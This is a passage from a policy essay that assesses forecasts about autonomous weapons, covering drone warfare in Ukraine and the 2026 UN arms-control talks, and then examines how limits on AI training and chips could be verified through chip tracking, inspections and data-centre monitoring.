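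They excluded drones whose operators make every targeting decision, and most armed drones in today's wars are of that kind. The typical weapon at the front in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. The pilot finds the target, decides to attack it and steers the drone into it until it explodes.

Many newer drones have terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone for the last several hundred metres (Litnarovych, 2026, *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*). The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to correct any drift, so the drone can hit the vehicle even after losing contact with the pilot. A person still chooses the target, and the drone becomes an autonomous weapon only if the software does that too, for example by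 searching an area for anything that looks like a tank.

| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | A person | A person | Millions a year in Ukraine alone |
| With terminal guidance | A person | Software | Tens of thousands of guidance kits in Ukraine |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | A few disputed or small-scale cases, and possibly thousands of strikes in 2026 |

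### Libya and the question of feasibility

The best-known early case comes from Libya. In March 2021 the UN published a report by the experts who monitor the country's arms embargo. They wrote that in 2020 forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 to hunt the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, closely resembles the example in the 2015 letter. The experts wrote that it could attack without a data link to its operator, a capability they called "fire, forget and find".

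Two months later, news reports around the world suggested that a drone had attacked people on its own for the first time. The experts had described what the weapon could do, but had not shown which mode its operators used or whether it killed anyone. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said it could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has published data from the drones that would contradict him. The case is good evidence that such weapons were feasible by 2020, but only weak evidence that anyone had used one autonomously.

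The evidence that autonomous weapons were feasible doesn't depend on the Libyan case. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. Israel sold it to several countries, including China. On a broad reading, then, autonomous weapons existed two decades before the letter. The signatories evidently meant a machine that recognises people or vehicles, which is harder to build. Evidence for that came in 2023, when Saker, a Ukrainian company, said that its Scout drone had carried out some strikes without a human operator, on a small scale. That was eight years after the letter, which fits its prediction of "years, not decades".

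### Cheap drones with people in control

Ukraine produced 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*, and planned to build 7 million drones in 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says drones now account for 95% of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts the price of an FPV drone at around $400, enough to buy a Kalashnikov in many countries.

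These figures count all drones, including those that are not autonomous, so they support the 2015 letter less than they seem to. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems used AI for navigation, target recognition and tracking, but typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person makes or approves the decision.

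Terminal guidance is spreading faster. In 2025 the Pentagon paid for 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukraine from Auterion, an American-German company, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a Financial Times report. Auterion's chief executive said humans would always select the targets. That is about one kit for every 90 FPV drones Ukraine made that year, but the true share of drones with terminal guidance is higher because Ukrainian companies also make their own modules. One of them, The Fourth Law, sells a module for roughly $50 and claims it raises the success rate of strikes up to fourfold.

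If that claim is right, armies have a strong reason to buy such modules. If one in five ordinary $400 drones hits its target, each hit costs $2,000. With a $50 module and an 80% success rate, each hit costs about $560. But soldiers have been less impressed than the makers. A drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle moving over rough ground.

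The strongest evidence that autonomous weapons have been used in large numbers dates from September 2026, when a defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions against targets inside Russia in three months. The Hornet is a one-way attack drone with a range of over 200 kilometres. Its optical system can detect, track and attack targets autonomously, and the source said most of the strikes had used AI guidance and targeting.

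If the software chose the targets in most of those strikes, autonomous weapons are already in regular use. But "AI guidance and targeting" could also mean that a person approved each target or assigned it before launch, and one unnamed source isn't enough to tell which. Activists who want a ban, and so have no reason to understate the weapons' use, said in November 2026 that drones that strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but had not been widely rolled out (Associated Press, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Even if every Hornet strike counted as autonomous, 40,000 a year would be less than 1% of Ukraine's planned drone output.

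*Game of drones* (2025), a report by the Warsaw think tank OSW, attributes the widespread use of drones to their low cost and ease of production. Demand for AI grew later, because both armies learned to jam the radio link between pilot and drone.

Ukraine's forces have also got round jamming by flying some drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that the share of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones that use a cable has risen from about 20% to 70%. A cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control until impact. Anyone who predicted in 2015 that war would push armies towards autonomy was right about the pressure, but probably would not have guessed that cables would relieve so much of it.

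### Other armies and armed groups

Reports from other wars often don't clearly distinguish piloted weapons from autonomous ones. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, refers to growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Most drones that reporters have described in these wars have a pilot or fly to coordinates entered beforehand.

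In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems only help analysts. In both accounts people gave the orders, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. But a person who approves a machine's suggestion in 20 seconds can satisfy the wording of a rule requiring human control without exercising much judgement.

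Several major powers have pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The letter's condition, that a major power push ahead, has therefore been met, and the race it predicted is under way. Its signatories expected one power's weapons programme to start the race, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably did more to start it, because it gave two large armies an urgent need for cheap drones.

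Terrorists and warlords obtained drones early. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels and Colombian rebels have since used similar methods. Hamas used small drones against Israeli watchtowers in October 2023. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have attacked ships in the Red Sea with long-range drones built from Iranian designs and parts. Tom Simpson had argued that Kalashnikovs spread mainly because governments handed them out. The Houthis fit that pattern, but Islamic State got its drones from shops.

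There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a weapon that chooses its own targets. Investigators might miss one, because the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person or software picked the target. But armed groups have little reason to use autonomy when piloted drones work and their opponents have few jammers. That could change as armies buy more jammers and as guidance modules become ordinary commercial products.

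In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, Brundage, Avin and colleagues thought it plausible that within five years terrorists would use commercial drones with AI as weapons and small groups would attack with coordinated swarms. By February 2023, attacks with ordinary drones had become common, but the AI-enabled attacks they described had not appeared.

### Chips were never the obstacle

Small weapons need little computing power. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small neural network on a board the size of a bank card. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano kit, made for robots and cameras, costs $249 and does up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It scores about 540 on the measure used for US export controls, a ninth of the 2022 threshold.

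Separate sanctions forbid the sale of such boards to Russia, but they have had limited effect. Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson module on a Chinese-made computer inside the V2U. *Russia's Molniya Drone Family Expands*, published by the Ukrainian government's UNITED24 Media, describes Chinese electronics in another family of Russian drones. These finds come from one side in the war, but outside researchers who have taken apart Russian weapons have also found many foreign parts.

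Training also takes little compute. One H100 running at a third of its top speed could repeat AlexNet's 2012 training run in under half an hour. Training today's vehicle-detection networks takes more compute but still needs only one or a few chips. Above all, an army needs video of real targets in mud, smoke and camouflage. By the end of 2024 a Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone footage, so Kai-Fu Lee's argument about data seems to hold up better for weapons than for language models.

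The hardware view, which held up well for frontier models, is therefore of little use for autonomous weapons. Allen and Chan's premise that cheap AI would be easy to obtain and hard to restrict fits small drones much better than large models. The remaining question was whether states could restrain themselves.

### The UN talks

The main forum for discussing limits on autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Each of its protocols limits one kind of weapon and binds the states that accept it. Its members set up an expert group on autonomous weapons at their 2016 review conference, and the group has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible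 for decisions to use weapons.

Decisions need consensus, so any member can block one. This has affected the group's instructions. In 2021 members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" and added that this was "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the elements could end up in a treaty or in a list of recommendations. The group made some progress under those terms. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). On 4 September 2026, the group adopted its final report by consensus (United Nations, 2026).

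The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaign Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Reuters' *Israel, Russia, US oppose UN members talks about regulating 'killer robots'* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent.

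*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the account clearly assigns blame, but it is detailed. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed every operative part of the proposal to mark it as disputed. A "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding" elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the prohibitions were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate", the verb used in 2021.

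The expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. States have made some progress, moving from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. At that pace, though, armies will have years of experience with autonomous weapons before states adopt any rule on them, whereas states banned blinding lasers before armies had such experience.

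Supporters of a treaty limiting autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines. No single country could then block it, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out.

### Votes and declarations

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have backed non-binding resolutions supporting further work on autonomous weapons. Its disarmament committee passed the first in November 2023, with 164 votes in favour and five against. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has not grown, and the United States, which voted in favour in 2023, voted against in 2025.

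The US government preferred its own document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon, and the revised version dropped the original's promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

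The two main rivals took up that promise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, when Xi visited Washington in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan compares the agreement to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that made accidental escalation less likely. She does not count it as arms control, because it limits nothing and includes no enforcement or verification.

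Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. A missile salvo against a fleet would surely count as "major", but a quadcopter that picks out one truck surely would not, so the agreement, if it holds, does not restrict the weapons in the 2015 letter.

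| Text | Who accepted it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | All CCW members | No |
| General Assembly resolutions (since 2023) | Around 160 states | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nearly 60 states, led by the US | No |
| Statement on nuclear decisions (2024) | United States and China | No |
| Incident channel and dialogue (September 2026) | United States and China | No |
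| Understanding on major military actions (November 2026) | United States and China, according to Bessent | No |
| CCW mandate for 2027–28 | All 128 CCW members | It binds nobody to a limit; states decide later whether the resulting text will |

Existing law still applies to all these weapons. An army that uses an autonomous drone has to distinguish soldiers from civilians just as it does with a rifle. But no binding international rule deals with autonomy itself.

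A declaration can still work, because Lamberth and Scharre found that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement has limited missile exports for decades. They think fear of retaliation in kind matters more, and cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Reciprocity offers some hope for restraint in nuclear decisions, where neither government wants a machine to start a war, but in Ukraine it works against restraint because each army copies whatever the other has found useful.

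Lamberth and Scharre also describe how easily an accident can end restraint. Germany and Britain held back from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German crews flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. An incident channel is meant for accidents like this and is close to what Richard Danzig recommended in 2018.

### The verdicts

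Allen and Chan wrote in 2017 that preventing expanded military use of AI was "likely impossible", because its advantages would be as irresistible as those of aircraft. The record supports them even though no government seriously tried to prevent it, because they had predicted that governments would be unwilling to try.

The opposite forecast, that states could achieve a ban or at least a norm, has held up worse. After twelve years of talks, the major military powers have accepted no prohibition. The mandate for 2027–28 keeps a treaty possible, but by the end of 2026 campaigners had won agreement only on the general idea that humans should stay in control, which is vague enough for Russia to say it complies.

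| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing expanded military use of AI is likely impossible | Allen and Chan | Held |
| Autonomous weapons are feasible within years of 2015, not decades | Future of Life Institute letter | Held |
| If a major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race follows | Future of Life Institute letter | Held, though the war in Ukraine was probably a bigger cause |
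| Autonomous weapons then become cheap and ubiquitous among significant military powers | Future of Life Institute letter | Held in part: they are cheap, but the ubiquitous drones have pilots |
| They then reach the black market and terrorists | Future of Life Institute letter | Untested: armed groups have piloted drones, and armies have only begun to mass-produce autonomous ones |
| Terrorists and small groups attack with AI-guided drones or swarms within five years | Brundage, Avin and colleagues | Failed |
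| States cannot achieve a ban on autonomous weapons | Heritage Foundation | Held up to December 2026 |
| States can achieve a ban or a norm | Campaigners | Failed so far for a ban; held in part for a norm, which is vague and voluntary |
| An early ban can hold, as the laser ban has | Campaigners | Untested: no ban exists, and it would no longer be early |
| A ban would not prevent autonomous weapons from existing | Ackerman | Untested |
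| A ban might hold for high-end autonomous weapons but not for cheap ones | Simpson | Untested |
| States can limit some military uses of AI | Scharre | Untested: the US–China statement on nuclear decisions is the best candidate, but nothing has yet put it under strain |
| Norms can slow the spread of military AI | Maas | Untested: no treaty contains them |
| Organised experts can help start arms control | Maas | Held in part: they helped to keep the UN talks going, without a treaty |
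| Many military AI systems stay prone to accidents despite human control | Maas | Untested: armies publish too little about their accidents |
| Rival states share an interest in preventing accidents that can support agreements | Danzig | Held in part: the US and China agreed on an incident channel but have shown no results |

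## Whether limits on AI can be verified

Governments have accepted only vague limits on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody knows how to check strict ones. Allen and Chan predicted this problem in 2017, writing that monitors would struggle to judge a weapon's AI without direct access to it. They also thought that AI development generally leaves few physical signs. Nine years later, they look right about weapons but wrong about training the largest models, which happens in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city.

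### Why inspecting a weapon proves so little

A treaty might let a drone follow a target that its operator has picked but forbid it to pick one itself. The permitted and forbidden drones may differ only in their software, so an inspector would have to examine the program and the neural network's weights. The inspector may be able to confirm from the program that the drone waits for a command, but nobody can reliably predict a neural network's behaviour by reading its weights, so the inspector would also have to test it on many scenes. Even a perfect result would hold only until the next update. Updates would not look suspicious, because armies have legitimate reasons to update their software constantly, such as countering new enemy jamming. A missile's range is easier to verify because it depends on the engine and fuel tanks, which take longer to replace than software.

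Inspectors could try to prevent changes to a drone's software by recording the approved program's cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file. Altering the file would change the hash, and a tamper-resistant chip in the drone could block any program whose hash didn't match. But the army would then go to war with a component that its rival had approved, and would worry that the rival had found a way to disable it. The army would also need the inspectors' consent for every urgent update. Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones in 2026, so checking each one once would take about 19,000 inspections a day.

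*AI Verification*, a 2021 CSET paper by Matthew Mittelsteadt, narrows the task to checking whether a weapon contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI can command. An inspector who can show that the image-recognition software has no connection to the trigger doesn't need to understand the neural network. The paper proposes tools for inspections and for continuous checks afterwards, including tamper-proofing. This seems workable for a few large, expensive systems, such as nuclear command posts, whose designers already keep functions apart. It is much less promising for a cheap drone in which one small board handles the camera, the steering and the fuse.

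Other proposals do not depend on inspecting software. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies record the operator's order for each strike and give a treaty body only the hash of the record. If somebody later questioned a strike, the army would have to produce the record, and the hash would show whether anyone had changed it. This protects secrets well, but it relies on the army to log every strike. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules on physical features that outsiders can observe. But a limit on a drone's size or range would also apply to remotely piloted drones, which armies are even less willing to give up.

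*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is also pessimistic about weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, partly for technical reasons and partly because they think few states would tolerate detailed outside scrutiny of their weapons.

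### What outsiders can see of a large training run

A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips or more. Only a few firms make these chips, so sales and customs records show roughly where they go. Satellites can photograph a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and its power demand is hard to disguise. Epoch AI has used public evidence to estimate the capacity of individual data centres without their owners' cooperation.

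This evidence shows that a large computer exists but gives little indication of what it is calculating. A site that trains a frontier model can look identical from above to one that serves a chatbot.

Small sites are also easier to miss. Sastry and colleagues' estimate for a 20,000-chip cluster implies 1.25 kilowatts a chip, so 5,000 chips need about 6 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres and factories use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could let clusters of about that size carry out a large run together. An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At a third of that speed, 5,000 of them perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in six months, so about twenty sites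 could match the computation used to train Grok 4 if the distance between them did not slow training. Together they would need 100,000 chips, far fewer than Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken into China.

Scher and Thiergart, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore track the chips rather than hunt for secret buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. A less intrusive method is to have each chip prove its location remotely. A server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer takes $t$ milliseconds to come back, the chip's distance $d$ from the server, in kilometres, is at most

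$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}$$

If a chip answers a signal in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

Chips that left the factory before tracking began are a bigger problem. Inspectors need a reliable starting count, and every year of untracked sales makes it less reliable.

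### How a full inspection scheme would work

States would want to know how AI chips are used as well as how many there are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, sets out a scheme for checking how chips are used. The team reviewed existing proposals, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to cheat. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months.

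A rule similar to one of Baker and colleagues' examples would bar anyone from widely deploying a frontier model before testing whether it would help people build weapons of mass destruction. Each state would first declare its large data centres and what they are doing, including the models, data and code involved. Baker and colleagues would prefer to keep the declared files confidential, with inspectors running agreed tests on them without reading them. The inspectors would then have four claims to check.

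**The declared models came from the declared data and code.** During training, developers save copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors could pick an interval at random, load the earlier copy, repeat that part of the training and see whether the result matches the later copy. If a developer falsified a fraction $f$ of the intervals and inspectors repeat $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

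$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If a tenth of the intervals were false and inspectors checked 30 at random, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one false interval. If the developer had saved 1,000 copies of the model, the inspectors would repeat only 3% of the computation. In practice they would have to allow for small differences, because two chips can round numbers differently. A dishonest developer might also design data or code to pass the check.

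To verify that models pass the agreed tests, inspectors would run the tests on secure hardware that hides the model's weights from them and the test questions from the developer. They would also have to confirm that the developer deploys the same model they tested.

Inspectors have to check that the declared work accounts for everything the data centres did. They use the number of chips and readings such as power use to estimate how much a site could have computed, then subtract the declared work. A site with 100,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed does about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If the estimate could be off by 5%, inspectors might miss 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That would be tolerable if the rule applied to training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But eight such sites could together hide enough computation for a forbidden run, so inspectors have to add up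 the errors across all of a state's sites.

The claim that no large data centres are missing from the declaration is the hardest to prove, because failing to find a hidden site doesn't show that none exists. To check it, inspectors would rely on chip records, satellite images, intelligence and reports from staff.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of instruments for checking these claims. They think a full version of any one layer could be enough on its own, so using several would provide backups.

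| Layer | How it works | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected logs of what they run | Basic versions are on sale | A state may not trust the chip's maker, and may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | Taps are ordinary equipment, but rivals have none that they both trust | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
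| Sensors and repeated calculations | Meters measure a site's activity, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the work | Meters are ordinary equipment, and repeating training is at the research stage | Clever data or code might fool the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, with precedents in other fields | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
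| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Ready, with precedents in other fields | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other's projects | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim the inspectors check worst. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that layer $i$ exposes a violation of claim $j$, and the layers are independent, the chance of catching a state that cheats as well as it can is

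$$P = \min_j \left[1 - \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})\right]$$

Three independent layers of verification that each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre would together expose it 87.5% of the time. Real layers are less independent; for example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence makes both whistleblowing and interviews less useful.

The scheme also puts the inspected state's secrets at risk. Its most valuable files pass through devices that a rival helped to approve, and a flaw in one of them could let the rival steal a model. Baker and colleagues would limit this risk by restricting inspections to very large computing projects and vetting every device. Some of the hardware could also block a forbidden calculation, which would give whoever controlled it power over another country's AI. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

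Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, a site whose hardware and software both sides have checked. A state could send encrypted records there, and the site would run an agreed program and release only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit. Each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the building, its chips or its programs, but only at this one small site rather than at every data centre in both countries.

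### How much of it is ready

Harack and colleagues think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can split training across small sites with little penalty, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties cover even secret military and intelligence uses of AI. This makes the estimate fairly robust technically, but governments may not make the effort it assumes.

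Baker and colleagues thought that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of research. Their most hopeful estimate was for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can inspect the chip's memory or restrict which other chips it communicates with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

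Some of the components needed for verification are already on sale. Many AI chips check at start-up that nobody has altered their basic software, and Nvidia sells chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it while the chip is working. Companies bought these features to protect their data from hackers and cloud providers. A government trying to deceive inspectors would hold the chips itself and have far more money, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand its tampering.

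Location checks have also come closer to use. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that uses communication delays to estimate a chip's location. Newsroom America reported in 2026 that the company had privately told a lawmaker that tracking was feasible. American interest in tracking comes from export controls rather than a treaty, but treaty checks would use much the same technology.

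More ambitious methods are still research projects. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites a recent demonstration that inspectors could learn whether a rule holds while seeing very little else, but the demonstration covered six narrow tasks and didn't involve a hostile state. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers it unproven that anyone could do this across a whole agreement.

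### The secrecy problem

Inspections can fail for political reasons even if every instrument works. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet government saw inspections as an opportunity for spying. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

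The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check whether a rival is complying can also reveal where it is vulnerable. As Daley explains, the problem is mildest for weapons that are separate from civilian life, such as missiles in silos. It is much worse for biotechnology, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs, and the factory around it is full of commercial secrets.

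AI data centres are large and easy to find, as missile silos are, but one cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the army. An inspector who measures its chips and network traffic to check a training limit also learns how fast the country could mobilise its computing for a war and where the bottlenecks are.

Encryption partly answers this objection, because a well-designed system can let an inspector confirm that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the model. But Daley points out that a series of compliance reports might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants inspected states to be able to check what the instruments collected,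 what the inspectors kept and who saw it.

His main argument is that improving one safeguard can worsen another. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state then provides less data, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the agreement at home cite the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the inspected state more afraid of spying. If this happens, better technology could make an agreement less likely.

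Daley's cycle is a plausible tendency, but better methods have helped in at least one case. Harack and colleagues note that new ways to verify missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed. A new method seems to help when it reveals more about compliance than about everything else. A device that reports one agreed fact is therefore more worth developing than one that collects a lot of data for AI to analyse.

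Better instruments also can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. During the test-ban debates, some scientists pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed that this was possible, and supporters stressed how difficult it was. Daley expects the same argument about hidden training runs, with somebody presenting every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is worthless. He recommends joint tests before negotiations begin, with published estimates of uncertainty. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and governments later built the group's ideas into the 1996 test-ban treaty, but the work took two decades, and AI changes too quickly to wait that long.

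### When the limit keeps shrinking

Better algorithms are a problem for any scheme that counts computation. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every $h$ months, a limit meant to stop that capability has to fall from $T_0$ to

$$T(t) = T_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

after $t$ months. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that $h$ was about eight months for language models, which would cut the limit to an eighth in two years. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would become 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is slightly less than the 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that inspectors could miss at the single site in the earlier example, so a scheme that was strict enough when states adopted it could be useless two years later without anyone cheating.

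States could keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites, but each reduction would cover more organisations that have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Eventually the scheme would resemble the "incredibly intrusive monitoring" that Shulman and Armstrong thought necessary in 2011. Limiting computation therefore seems better for slowing the frontier, where compute needs are highest, than for permanently denying a capability to everyone.

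Daley suggests a more modest bargain with the same instruments. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could still carry it out. This would give each side early warning of the other's runs. He admits that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to accept even this. Inspectors would also have to find a forbidden run before someone has trained and copied the model, because after that it would be too late to prevent anything.

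Inference is harder to monitor than training. Reasoning models can solve harder problems when they have more time to work, so a developer can get new capabilities from an existing model without a large training run. To monitor inference, inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre. That can't work for an open-weight model, since anyone may already have a copy.

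Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could therefore serve users but could hardly take part in a large training run. This seems one of the most practical ideas for data centres, because inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but not the code, which would reveal few secrets. It does nothing about harmful uses of a finished model.

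Verification mostly can't cover small models. Baker and colleagues left small-scale computing out of their scheme, partly because covering it could mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. They note that this gap would weaken limits on military AI, since small models are often enough for narrow military jobs. The technical prospects for verification are therefore best where 2010s writers who focused on hardware expected, and worst for the drones that campaigners most wanted to ban.

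### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

No government has agreed to let a rival check any limit on its AI. The United States and China have agreed only to hold a dialogue and to warn each other through an incident channel. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments announced both measures when Xi visited Washington later that month.

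Both governments published brief descriptions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House wrote that the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and next meet by November. The Chinese version differs mainly in using "AI" instead of "super intelligence". Xinhua's short report *Urgent* (2026) gives no more detail about how the channel would work. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

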